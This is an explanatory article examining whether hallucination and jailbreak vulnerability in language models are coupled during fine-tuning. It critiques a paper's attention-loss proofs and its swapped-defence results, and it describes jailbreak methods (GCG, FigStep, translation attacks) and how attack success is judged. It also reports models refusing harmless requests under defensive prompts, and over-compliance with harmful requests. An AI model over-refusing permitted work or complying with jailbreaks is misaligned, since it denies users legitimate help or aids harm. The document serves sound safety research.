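# Do hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability rise and fall together during fine-tuning?

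## What it means for two safety measures to move together

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers rarely release a model straight after its first, very large round of training. They usually fine-tune it first, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it can, for example, follow instructions or answer questions about a hospital's procedures. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and it can change behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change.

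Two such side effects, hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, matter for safety. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. *DataShield* (2026) describes a jailbreak as an attempt to bypass a model's safety rules, through a carefully designed prompt or repeated interaction, and draw out a response that the model would normally refuse. A model's jailbreak vulnerability is how readily it gives harmful help in response to such attempts. Fine-tuning can make either failure more or less common, and researchers disagree about whether the two changes are connected.

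Short factual questions are easy to score, whereas jailbreak testing requires attacks and a person or program to judge the replies. If hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability rise and fall together for a common reason, a factual quiz could give early warning that a fine-tuned model's refusals are weakening, and one repair might fix both problems. If they trade off, every repair for one has to be checked for its effect on the other.

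Developers can easily miss the connection if they test only capability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) examined a method for suppressing unwanted traits during fine-tuning, which earlier work had validated on capability alone. When used against hallucination, the method cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer by 39 to 85 percentage points on three models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moved by at most 2.1 points. Safety improved in this case, but the exam scores would not have revealed a decline either.

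### Losses and rates

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly by some chosen standard. For language models, the usual loss is the negative log-probability of a given text, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. This loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short distance against the gradient, then computes a new gradient and repeats. The training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and researchers can test the checkpoints afterwards to see how behaviour changed during training.

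Gradients exist only for quantities that vary smoothly with the model's weights. Whether an answer is false or an attack worked is judged from the finished text, which a tiny change in the weights usually leaves unchanged. Researchers therefore use both a surrogate loss, which is a differentiable quantity that stands in for a behaviour, and a behavioural rate, which is how often the model's written answers are judged to show that behaviour.

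Hallucination can be measured with a surrogate or a behavioural rate. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its surrogate is the log-probability that the model assigns to each of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. Its behavioural rate is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which common misconceptions can lead to false answers. For jailbreaks, a standard surrogate is the negative log-probability of one chosen harmful text, which *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses as its attack loss. The matching behavioural rate is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful.

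A surrogate can change a lot while the behaviour barely changes. If the probability of a harmful text rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls by 6.9 (own arithmetic), but the model still almost never writes the text. The behaviour can also change while the surrogate barely does, because the model may give the same harmful advice in other words while the chosen text remains improbable. *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* (2022) describes this problem in language tasks, where training typically scores single words and evaluation often scores whole sentences. For one family of translation models, it reports only a weak correlation between the loss and translation quality.

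Behavioural rates are closer to what people care about, but they depend on what the tester decides to count. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a hallucination only when a model wrongly answers a question that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Questions that the model gets wrong both before and after fine-tuning don't add to that count, though they do lower a plain accuracy score.

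The choice of judge can affect ASR more than any other factor. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of attack, translation into less common languages, with 50 harmful requests on three models. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 attempts as successes (96.0%), while a language model following written scoring instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help.

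ASR also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing ASRs: the underlying quantities must be comparable, and each ASR must validly measure its own quantity. Anyone tracking ASR through fine-tuning should at least keep the judge, the prompts and the number of attempts the same at every checkpoint, because otherwise an apparent change in the model may come from a change in the test.

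### The sign trap

An attack loss is the negative log-probability of a harmful text, so it falls when the harmful text becomes more likely. If that probability rises from 1% to 50%, the loss drops from about 4.6 to 0.7 (own arithmetic). A drop like this would be a good sign on an ordinary training chart, but here it means the model has become far more vulnerable.

| Measure | What a fall means |
|---|---|
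| Negative log-probability of a correct answer | The correct answer is more likely |
| Negative log-probability of a false answer | The false answer is more likely |
| Negative log-probability of a harmful text | The harmful text is more likely |
| Negative log-probability of a refusal | The refusal is more likely |
| Accuracy on factual questions | More wrong answers |
| Attack success rate | Fewer successful attacks |

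A single chart can mix measures for which higher is better with measures for which higher is worse. One figure in Tang and colleagues shows MMLU accuracy, for which higher is better, alongside safety measures for which higher means less safe and a hallucination score for which higher means more hallucination. Correlations between such measures are easy to read backwards. For example, a negative correlation between factual accuracy and ASR means that factual errors and successful jailbreaks rise together.

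### Four things "together" can mean

Even with the signs straight, "they move together" can refer to four different observations, and they support very different conclusions.

The most familiar is two curves over the steps of a single training run. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 8,000 facts that the model already knew and 8,000 that it did not. Accuracy on other known facts, held out of training, peaked at 93% within the first one or two passes through the data. It then fell by about 15 points while the model was still absorbing the new facts. (This reproduces a finding of Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, who saw hallucination rise linearly as models learned new facts.)

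If someone had also measured ASR at those checkpoints and found it climbing during the decline, the two measures would correlate. But so would any other quantity that drifts steadily during training, such as the distance of the weights from their starting point, because two perfectly straight trends have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1 whatever they measure (own algebra). A single run therefore shows only when the measures changed under one recipe, which may be a useful warning for someone repeating that recipe. Evidence of coupling, a tendency to change together for a reason beyond the shared time trend, would have to come from something else, such as bumps in one curve that coincide with bumps in the other.

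Within a single training run, two measures can move together simply because both change as training proceeds. Comparing separately trained models avoids this problem. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting models either on data that instil sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or on data that instil hallucination. The attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was higher after the hallucination data for all three models: 61% against 8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 72% against 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 91% against 48% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each figure comes from a single run, but gaps this large in the same direction on three models are hard to attribute to noise. The results justify predicting weaker refusals after training on that hallucination data. They don't isolate the reason, because the two datasets may well differ in much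 besides how many falsehoods they contain.

To compare gradients, a researcher takes one checkpoint, computes the gradients of two surrogate losses, and checks whether they point in the same direction. This involves no change in behaviour, but the result supports a prediction about the next small training step from those weights.

Finally, a researcher can intervene by changing one part of the fine-tuning and measuring both behaviours afterwards. Only this design supports a causal claim directly. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated their run without the unknown facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable, so the unknown facts had caused the earlier drop in accuracy rather than fine-tuning itself.

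Even then, the causal claim is only about the intervention, not about whether one behaviour affects the other. Tang and colleagues tested a form of steering, which means adding or subtracting a fixed direction in the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). They added a "hallucination" direction during fine-tuning and removed it for testing, with the aim of reducing how much training builds the trait into the weights. On Llama, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61% to 22%. The hallucination score, which cannot exceed 100%, was still 94.6% afterwards, so it had fallen by at most 5.4 points (own arithmetic). So small a reduction in hallucination can hardly explain the stronger refusals. The intervention affected both behaviours, probably by partly separate routes. A stronger case for a link between the behaviours themselves would need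 several unrelated ways of reducing hallucination that all shifted ASR in the same direction.

### The one-step rule

The gradient comparison has a precise basis. Take two losses, A and B, and let g and h be their gradients at the current weights. If the weights shift by a small amount d, loss B changes by about h · d, where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step of size s down the gradient of A means d = −s g. Substituting gives

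change in B ≈ −s (g · h),

with an error that shrinks as the square of s. A positive dot product means that training on A also lowers B, and a negative one means that it raises B.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived the rule to find which training examples help or hurt a given prediction. They checked it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Across 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978. That agreement is excellent, but the network had only 240,000 weights and was trained with small steps. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) applies the same first-order expansion to language models to score how much individual training examples degrade safety. The rule is simple to check in any new setting by taking the step and comparing the actual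 change in B with the predicted one.

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients leaves the cosine of the angle between them, the gradient cosine:

cos φ = (g · h) / (|g| |h|), so that change in B ≈ −s |g| |h| cos φ.

The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which proposed a way to train one network on several tasks at once, treats any negative value as a conflict between tasks.

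A toy model with two weights illustrates the rule, using invented numbers. Let g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3). Both have length 5 and their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. With a step size of 0.01, loss B falls by about 0.24. If B is an attack loss that starts at 2.00, the step lowers it to about 1.76 and raises the probability of the harmful text from 13.5% to about 17.2%.

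Interpreting a gradient cosine, even one as high as 0.96, requires knowing which texts the two losses score. If A is the negative log-probability of a false answer, a step that lowers both losses makes both failures more likely. If A is the negative log-probability of a *correct* answer, the same step teaches the model a fact but makes it easier to attack, so the high cosine indicates a trade-off.

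The cosine also discards size. Shrink h to (0.04, 0.03) and the cosine is still 0.96, but B falls by only 0.0024.

The rule as written also assumes plain gradient descent. Garima and colleagues note that the formula needs changing for other optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used for language models and rescales each weight's step separately. This rescaling can reverse the effect on B. With g = (4, 1) and h = (1, −3), the dot product is 1, so a plain step on A lowers B slightly. Adam's first step moves every weight by roughly the same amount, here in the direction (−1, −1). Since h · (−1, −1) = +2, B goes up (own algebra).

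The cosine between two gradients may not reveal much about the outcome of a whole run. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs in every epoch and found that their presence or absence did not track the networks' performance well.

### Three positions

Jin and colleagues hold that hallucinations and jailbreaks arise from the same optimisation dynamics, so a defence against one should help against the other. Mahmoud and colleagues hold that some internal components carry both hallucination and refusal information, so making a model more truthful tends to weaken its refusals. A third view is that the direction and strength of the relationship depend on the training data, the objective and how long training lasts. The results of Tang and colleagues fit this view best, because they varied with the trait, the model and the safety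 benchmark.

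## The argument that both failures follow one optimisation process

The argument for a shared cause began with the observation that a defence against one failure could also reduce the other. Jin and colleagues showed a visual illusion to two vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Both models misjudged the lengths of the lines, but answered correctly once the researchers added a prompt written to stop jailbreaks. A method for reducing hallucination also led the models to refuse jailbreak prompts that had worked before.

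Jin and colleagues base their explanation on attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each piece of the input counts towards the next word. One part of a prompt can affect how the model processes another part only through attention, so an attacker's wording must change the reply by changing what the model attends to or the information it gets from there. If misdirected attention also causes factual errors, one kind of disturbance could produce both failures and one repair could prevent both. Jin and colleagues regard this link as intrinsic to large models, rather than a result of particular training data.

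### An attack loss and an attention loss

To express the idea mathematically, Jin and colleagues reduce the model to a single attention block. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each token the model generates, the block gives every input position a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, and the block uses them to average the content at those positions. A final layer uses this average to compute a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

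The jailbreak loss is the negative log-probability of a chosen harmful text. For the other loss, the experimenter picks a target position t in the input. If a_t is the attention weight on that position and a_j the weight on some other position j, the loss for one output token is

attention loss = −log a_t + λ Σ log a_j,

where the sum covers every position except t. The loss for a whole answer adds this up over all its tokens. Minimising it pulls attention towards t and away from everything else. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the pull away from other positions counts. Jin and colleagues call λ a regularisation strength, although it puts no limit on how far the model or the prompt may change, which is what regularisation usually does in fine-tuning.

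The paper calls the whole expression the hallucination loss, because a model that attends to the wrong place may drift from the facts. "Attention loss" is a safer name, since the formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. A lower loss should mean more errors if t is irrelevant to the question, and fewer if t holds the key fact. The paper presents the loss as a way to model and mitigate hallucinations, but doesn't specify which kind of position the experiments used.

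### Why the two losses might behave alike

*Proposition 4.1* in the paper assumes that every non-target logit is a fraction β of the target's logit, and every non-target attention weight is a fraction η of the target's weight. According to the proposition, the values of the two losses approach the same limit if both sets of fractions shrink towards zero and λ shrinks towards zero much faster than β.

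The intuition is reasonable. When a model is confident, one token takes nearly all the probability, and attention often concentrates on a few positions. Jin and colleagues argue that adversarial optimisation strengthens both tendencies. Each loss then measures how close a single token or position is to taking all the probability or attention.

*Proposition 4.2* concerns the direction of the gradients and matters more for the question of coupling. Jin and colleagues differentiate both losses with respect to the input embeddings, and both gradients contain a term for how attention shifts when the input changes. They argue that for large λ this term dominates the gradient of the attention loss and aligns it with the gradient of the jailbreak loss. A change to the input that lowered one loss would then also lower the other.

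### The 80-step runs

Jin and colleagues tested both propositions on LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, with image inputs disabled. They ran 80 optimisation steps for each of 50 commonsense questions. For the jailbreak loss, they used GCG, an automated attack that uses gradients to adjust 20 tokens at the end of a prompt to make the model more likely to write a chosen text. For the attention loss, they fixed a target position.

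Both losses fell on both models, and so did the measured versions of β and η. The researchers then repeated the runs with λ at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and compared the two losses' gradients. For MiniGPT-4, the cosine similarities between the gradients were 0.934, 0.934, 0.939 and 0.968. The Spearman correlation, which here compares how the two gradients rank their entries by size, rose from 0.958 to 0.977 on MiniGPT-4 and from 0.934 to 0.966 on LLaVA-1.5.

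Chance can't produce cosines like these, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine further than about 0.03 from zero (own arithmetic). If the gradients do come from an attack objective and a measure of hallucination, their agreement is the best evidence for a common process inside the model.

The falling losses are much weaker evidence. The paper describes a separate optimisation procedure for each loss, and any working optimiser should reduce its own loss, so a shared downward trend is not evidence of coupling. A more informative run would optimise only the attention loss and measure how the jailbreak loss changed.

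Jin and colleagues write that a joint decline in the two losses would suggest that one process can reduce both vulnerabilities. But a declining jailbreak loss means that the attacks are making progress. The direction of the attention loss is less clear, because the researchers describe maximising it but report results in which it falls. With a cosine near 0.93, lowering the attention loss should also help the attacker, and raising it should hinder the attacker. The practical lesson therefore depends on whether they raised or lowered the attention loss and on whether attending to t was helpful.

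### Swapping the defences

The behavioural tests don't rely on this mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested two hallucination remedies, OPERA and VCD (visual contrastive decoding), and two jailbreak defences, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, each against both problems. The hallucination remedies change how the model chooses its next token, and the jailbreak defences add instructions to the prompt.

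They measured hallucination by the percentage of correct answers on HallusionBench and AutoHallusion, two sets of 500 questions designed to provoke false answers about images. They measured jailbreak vulnerability by the attack success rate (ASR) of FigStep, which delivers a harmful request as text inside an image, and MML, which links material in the text and the image.

| Method | Designed against | HallusionBench correct, LLaVA-1.5 | HallusionBench correct, MiniGPT-4 | FigStep ASR, LLaVA-1.5 | FigStep ASR, MiniGPT-4 |
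|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 19.6% | 15.2% | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | Hallucination | 42.8% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 27.4% |
| VCD | Hallucination | 35.6% | 33.2% | 30.6% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Jailbreaks | 32.4% | 30.4% | 36.4% | 28.6% |
| AdaShield-Static | Jailbreaks | 30.2% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.6% |

The results on AutoHallusion and MML show the same pattern. Methods helped in all 16 cases where they were tested on the problem they were not designed for. Jailbreak defences raised correctness by 10.6 to 15.2 percentage points, and hallucination remedies cut ASR by 40.4 to 51.6 points. The hallucination remedies OPERA and VCD beat Goal Prioritization, a purpose-built jailbreak defence, on both attacks and both models.

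Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gains in correctness. With 500 independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the smallest gain is about 5 points either way (own arithmetic), roughly half the gain.

The ranking of the methods fits a single cause less well. If all four corrected one shared fault, the methods that reduced hallucination most should also tend to be the most effective against jailbreaks. On both hallucination benchmarks and both models, the order from best to worst was OPERA, VCD, Goal Prioritization, AdaShield-Static. On both attacks and both models, the order was AdaShield-Static, VCD, OPERA, Goal Prioritization. The rank correlation between these two orders is −0.4 (own arithmetic). Four methods are too few to establish a negative relation, but the least effective method against hallucination was the most effective against jailbreaks. Most of the benefit could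 come from separate effects that each method happens to combine.

### Nobody changed the weights

None of these experiments involved fine-tuning. GCG changes the end of the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed, the attention loss comes from disturbances to the input embeddings, and all four defences act at inference. The results concern changes to a fixed model's input or decoding, and leave open whether training a model to hallucinate less also makes it harder to jailbreak.

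The paper's wording makes this gap easy to miss. Jin and colleagues describe the gradient cosine as a measure of alignment "in parameter space", and infer that minimising either loss moves the model's parameters in a similar way. Yet they differentiate with respect to input embeddings in their propositions, and optimise prompts and attention targets in their runs. If they computed gradients for the weights, they don't say which weights or how.

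The distinction matters because two losses can have identical input gradients but opposite weight gradients. For example, a model might have one input x and one weight w, with loss A equal to −wx and loss B equal to −(1 − w)x. At w = 0.5 and x = 1, raising the input lowers both losses at the same rate, so the cosine between their input gradients is 1. Raising the weight lowers A and raises B, so the cosine between their weight gradients is −1 (own algebra). Real models are far more complicated, but nothing about them rules this out in general. A cosine of 0.968 between input gradients therefore does not predict what a fine-tuning step will do.

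### Checking the claim about equal losses

The proof of Proposition 4.1 assumes the result it is meant to establish, because it sets the difference between the two losses to zero and solves for the attention ratios η. A model would need these ratios for its losses to be equal, but a real model's ratios depend on its weights and its input, and the proof gives no reason for them to take these values. The exponent in the solution also changes sign between two consecutive lines. With the sign that the algebra gives, the exponential grows as λ shrinks, although the proposition requires the ratios to vanish.

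The proof also mistakenly leaves the target token out of the softmax denominator, which should include every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the target has a logit of 20, and all the others have logits of 0. The model is then almost certain of the target, and the true loss is about 0.00007. The formula in the proof gives −9.6, which would correspond to a probability of about 15,000 (own arithmetic).

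For any fixed positive λ, a corrected proof can't reach the same conclusion. The jailbreak loss never goes below zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the attention loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a weight approaches minus infinity as the weight approaches zero.

Take λ = 0.1, one of the values in the experiments, and an input with 99 non-target positions. Let each of them have one thousandth of the target's attention. The weights must add up to 1, so the target's weight is 1/1.099, or about 0.910, and every other weight is about 0.00091. For one output token,

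−log 0.910 + 0.1 × 99 × log 0.00091 ≈ 0.09 − 69.3 ≈ −69.

If attention is concentrated further, so that each non-target position has one millionth of the target's weight, the loss drops to about −137 (own arithmetic). The target's share of attention rises only from 91% to 99.99%, and most of the drop in loss comes from shrinking weights that were already tiny.

The proposition avoids this by sending λ to zero. If λ shrinks fast enough to cancel the growing logarithms, the attention loss approaches zero. For the jailbreak loss to approach zero, the target logit must also grow, a condition the proposition leaves out. Shrinking β only pushes the other logits towards zero, and in a large vocabulary, tokens with zero logits can together still hold a lot of probability. With a target logit of 10 and 31,999 others at zero, the target has a probability of only 41% and the loss is about 0.90 (own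 arithmetic).

Under all these conditions, both losses tend to zero. But so does any negative log-probability as its chosen text becomes certain, whether that text is a harmful instruction or a correct date. The shared limit means only that success has the same value on both scales, and it doesn't show that reducing one loss reduces the other.

The measured decline in β adds little support to this argument, because β is based on ratios of logits. Adding the same number to every logit changes these ratios but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 to logits of 10 and 1 raises the ratio of the second to the first from 0.1 to 0.55 (own arithmetic).

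### Checking the claim about aligned gradients

Proposition 4.1 requires λ to be near zero and Proposition 4.2 requires it to be much larger than 1, so no single setting satisfies both. Jin and colleagues report that the two loss curves become more similar as λ rises, which fits awkwardly with Proposition 4.1, under which the losses should match when λ is near zero.

The gradient of the attention loss, as printed, also contains an error that changes what λ does. For each input position j, let v_j be the direction in which moving the input embedding raises the model's raw attention score for j. Let v̄ be the average of all these directions, weighted by attention. For one output token, the printed gradient is

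−a_t (v_t − v̄) + λ Σ a_j (v_j − v̄),

where the sum again leaves out t. Deviations from a weighted average always cancel when they carry the same weights. The sum over the other positions must therefore equal −a_t (v_t − v̄), and the whole expression reduces to

−(1 + λ) a_t (v_t − v̄).

Here λ changes the gradient's length but not its direction (own algebra), so for a given input its cosine with the jailbreak gradient should be the same at λ = 0.1 and λ = 100. However, the reported cosines for MiniGPT-4 rise from 0.934 to 0.968, so they must reflect a different gradient from the printed one, different inputs for different values of λ, or both.

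The mistake is a missing logarithm. The printed expression uses the derivative of the attention weight a_j, but the loss contains log a_j. Let s_j be the raw attention score for position j. Softmax gives log a_j = s_j − log Σ exp(s_k), with this sum over all positions. The derivative of s_j is v_j, and the derivative of the second term is v̄, so the derivative of log a_j is simply v_j − v̄, without the factor a_j. The correct gradient is

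−(v_t − v̄) + λ Σ (v_j − v̄).

These deviations are no longer weighted by attention, so they generally don't cancel, and λ does affect the direction (own algebra). They do cancel when all the non-target positions have equal attention, because their weighted and unweighted averages are then equal.

A small example shows how much λ can turn the gradient. Suppose the target has half of the attention and v_t = (1, 0), and two other positions have weights of 0.4 and 0.1, with directions (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then v̄ = (0.5, 0.3), and the correct gradient is (−0.5 − λ, 0.3 − 0.6λ). This is (−0.6, 0.24) at λ = 0.1 and (−100.5, −59.7) at λ = 100. The cosine between those two vectors is 0.61, so raising λ turns the gradient by more than 50 degrees (own arithmetic), whereas the printed formula would give no turn.

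The corrected formula no longer conflicts with the measurements, but it still doesn't support the argument that a large λ brings the gradients closer together. As λ grows, the correct gradient approaches the direction of Σ (v_j − v̄), and whether that direction is closer to the jailbreak gradient depends on the model and the prompt.

The deeper weakness is the step from a shared term to a shared direction. In the single-block model, the gradient of the jailbreak loss is

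Σ a_j c_j (v_j − v̄),

summed over all positions, where c_j is the rate at which the loss rises as the model attends more to position j (own algebra). Both gradients do combine the same vectors, v_j − v̄, and Proposition 4.2 is right about that much. But the coefficients decide where each combination points, and they come from different places. In the attention loss they are fixed at −1 for the target and λ for everything else. In the jailbreak loss they depend on what the text at each position does to the probability of the harmful answer.

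If only the content at the target position affects the harmful answer in the example at λ = 0.1, the two gradients have a cosine of 0.99 when attending to that position makes the answer more likely. The cosine is −0.99 when attending to it makes the answer less likely, perhaps because the position holds a safety instruction (own arithmetic). The shared vectors are identical in both cases, so the gradients can be strongly aligned or strongly opposed, and only measurement can show which occurs.

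### Other explanations for the swapped defences

The behavioural results don't depend on the proofs, so they need a separate check. VCD, one of the two hallucination remedies, has little to do with attention, although Jin and colleagues describe both as based on reallocating it. VCD runs the model on the clean image and on a noisy copy, then uses the difference between the two sets of logits to lower the scores of tokens that the noisy copy favours. This adjustment comes after the attention layers. VCD cuts FigStep's ASR on MiniGPT-4 from 74.8% to 25.2%, but a shared fault in attention is only one possible explanation.

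It isn't clear that VCD reduces hallucination in the intended way. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in the swapped-defence tests, with yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The model wrongly said yes in 257 cases, and VCD pushed it further towards yes in 96.5% of them. The size of the push was almost unrelated to whether the answer was a hallucination.

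*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) describes the same drift towards "yes" and explains how it can still raise a benchmark score. If a model says no too often, extra yeses make its answers more balanced and raise accuracy. On one set of questions where the model already favoured yes, VCD lowered accuracy. Bendre and colleagues got the same kind of gain without contrasting images, by adding one fixed number to every yes-or-no decision. This gave 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for ordinary greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token), and beat all three contrastive methods they tested.

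For image captions, they traced the gains to a filter that comes with VCD and discards unlikely tokens, which makes the model's choices closer to greedy decoding. With plain sampling, 57.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. The figure was 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with the filter alone and 50.0% with greedy decoding. When they kept the filter but replaced VCD's correction with random noise of similar size, it was 51.4%. These tests didn't use HallusionBench or AutoHallusion, so they don't refute the gains that Jin and colleagues report, but they make it unsafe to conclude from those gains that the mechanism was repaired.

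They also don't explain why VCD reduced jailbreaks. Near-greedy decoding should push a model towards its most common response, and with a starting ASR of 74.8%, that response was usually compliance. The drop to 25.2% therefore needs another explanation, and the noise substitute used by Bendre and colleagues would be a good way to look for one. If random noise of the same size cut ASR as much, the explanation would be that the attacks are fragile.

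The jailbreak defences also contain instructions that could help with a visual puzzle, whatever their effect on safety. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, AdaShield-Static includes an instruction to examine the image carefully. Goal Prioritization includes worked examples and makes the model write out its thoughts before a final answer. A control prompt could keep the advice to look closely and think first but drop all mention of harm. If that prompt raised correctness on HallusionBench by the same 10.6 to 15.2 points, the improvement would have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

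A low ASR can also come from a model that refuses too much. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) gave harmless requests to vision-language models protected by the fixed-prompt version of AdaShield, and the models often declined even to describe safe pictures. The researchers then told three models to add an apology after every answer. This brought FigStep's ASR close to zero, although the instruction did not stop the models from answering first. On a benchmark of only harmless questions, the same instruction raised the measured refusal rate from 0 to nearly 100%.

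Jin and colleagues report no refusal rate on harmless requests, and they don't name the judge that labelled replies as unsafe. The choice of judge matters because Guo and colleagues found that a search for refusal phrases and Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, agreed about as often as chance would predict. Estimates of the starting attack success rate also differ. For LLaVA-1.5-7B under FigStep, Jin and colleagues give 82.2%, while Guo and colleagues measured 65.6% and quote 90.4% from earlier work. The drops of 46 to 54 points that Jin and colleagues report are larger than this 25-point spread between studies, so at least some of the decline is probably real.

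Excessive refusal wouldn't explain the rest of the pattern, either. Refusing to answer a question about an illusion shouldn't count as a correct answer, so more refusals ought to lower correctness on HallusionBench. For the jailbreak prompts, explaining both fewer harmful replies and more correct ones requires a shared cause or two separate effects, such as greater caution and closer inspection of the image.

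The image input is another reason to consider the gradient runs separately from the defence tests. Guo and colleagues argue that image input makes vision-language models easy to jailbreak. In their plots of internal activations, safe and unsafe instructions were separate when the model received only text, but overlapped when it also received an image. The plots support this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, the gradient runs switched off the input that makes FigStep work.

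### What is missing and what survives

The most important missing control is an unrelated loss. Jin and colleagues compared the attention loss only with the jailbreak loss, so their cosine of 0.934 has no baseline. A few input tokens or embedding dimensions might dominate every gradient in these models, and then the loss for writing a harmless sentence would look just as aligned. Measuring the cosine for that loss on the same 50 prompts would take little compute. A result near 0.1 would make the reported alignment hard to dismiss, while one near 0.93 would suggest no special link between the attention and jailbreak losses.

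The paper also reports no repeated runs with different random seeds and no uncertainty intervals for the cosines. A reader can't tell whether the rise from 0.934 to 0.968 comes from changing λ or from variation between runs, or whether some prompts have cosines far below the average.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper or replicated its gradient runs. A December 2025 copy of the bibliographic database dblp lists the work by Jin and colleagues only as a preprint. The critiques of VCD concern one of the four methods and don't discuss jailbreaks.

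The swapped-defence results are the best supported. On two models, four interventions at inference reduced both failures by more than sampling error would explain. Anyone deploying one of these methods has good reason to test its effect on both failures. The results don't establish that either failure causes the other, and the reversed ranking of the methods suggests that they work through at least partly different mechanisms.

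A narrower version of the gradient claim may also hold, namely that in these two models, the changes to a text input that concentrate attention on a chosen position closely resemble those that make a chosen text more likely. This would be useful for studying attacks, provided that an unrelated loss didn't show the same resemblance. Testing whether the claim extends to fine-tuning would require computing the gradients with respect to the weights, replacing the attention loss with the probability of actual false answers, taking a training step, and checking whether both behaviours changed.

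## The argument that both failures come from answering too readily

The shared cause could be how readily a model answers at all, which is a simpler explanation than one based on attention. A model that rarely declines to answer will go wrong both when asked about a drug that doesn't exist, where it should say so, and when asked for help with a weapon, where it should refuse.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this tendency over-compliance. They define it as satisfying a user's request even when this compromises truth, safety or integrity, and compare it to people lying because they feel others expect an answer. Other researchers had already proposed that models hallucinate because training rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Gao and colleagues treat both guessing and giving in to harmful requests as forms of over-compliance.

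Suppose a model answers 20% of the requests it should decline, and fine-tuning raises this to 50%. Given 100 unanswerable questions and 100 harmful requests, it will now fabricate 50 answers and comply with 50 harmful requests, up from 20 of each (own arithmetic). It would have answered questions about facts it knows anyway, so its errors on those need not change.

The account therefore predicts that hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability will rise and fall together only on some measures of hallucination. A quiz on familiar facts would not detect a model's greater readiness to answer, and neither would a multiple-choice test that doesn't let the model decline. Accuracy, measured as the share of all questions answered correctly, could even improve. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 100 answerable questions, and one guess in ten is right. If it attempts 50% of them instead of 20%,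 its correct answers rise from 2 to 5 and its false ones from 18 to 45.

### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues looked for the source of hallucination in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's information after attention has gathered it. These layers contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, each of which adds a small vector to its layer's output.

The researchers put general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA to each model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, and left out cases where it admitted not knowing. For each neuron j, they then measured

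contribution of j = |h_j| / |h|,

where h_j is the vector that the neuron adds, h is the layer's whole output, and the bars denote length. They averaged this over the words that state the answer and, separately, over the rest of the reply.

Next they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The probe gives each neuron a weight θ_j and estimates the probability that an answer is false as σ(Σ θ_j x_j), where x_j is the neuron's contribution and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to Σ |θ_j|, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Only the answer words of false replies count as positive examples. (The printed formula for the labels reverses this, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) The neurons with positive weights are called "H-Neurons".

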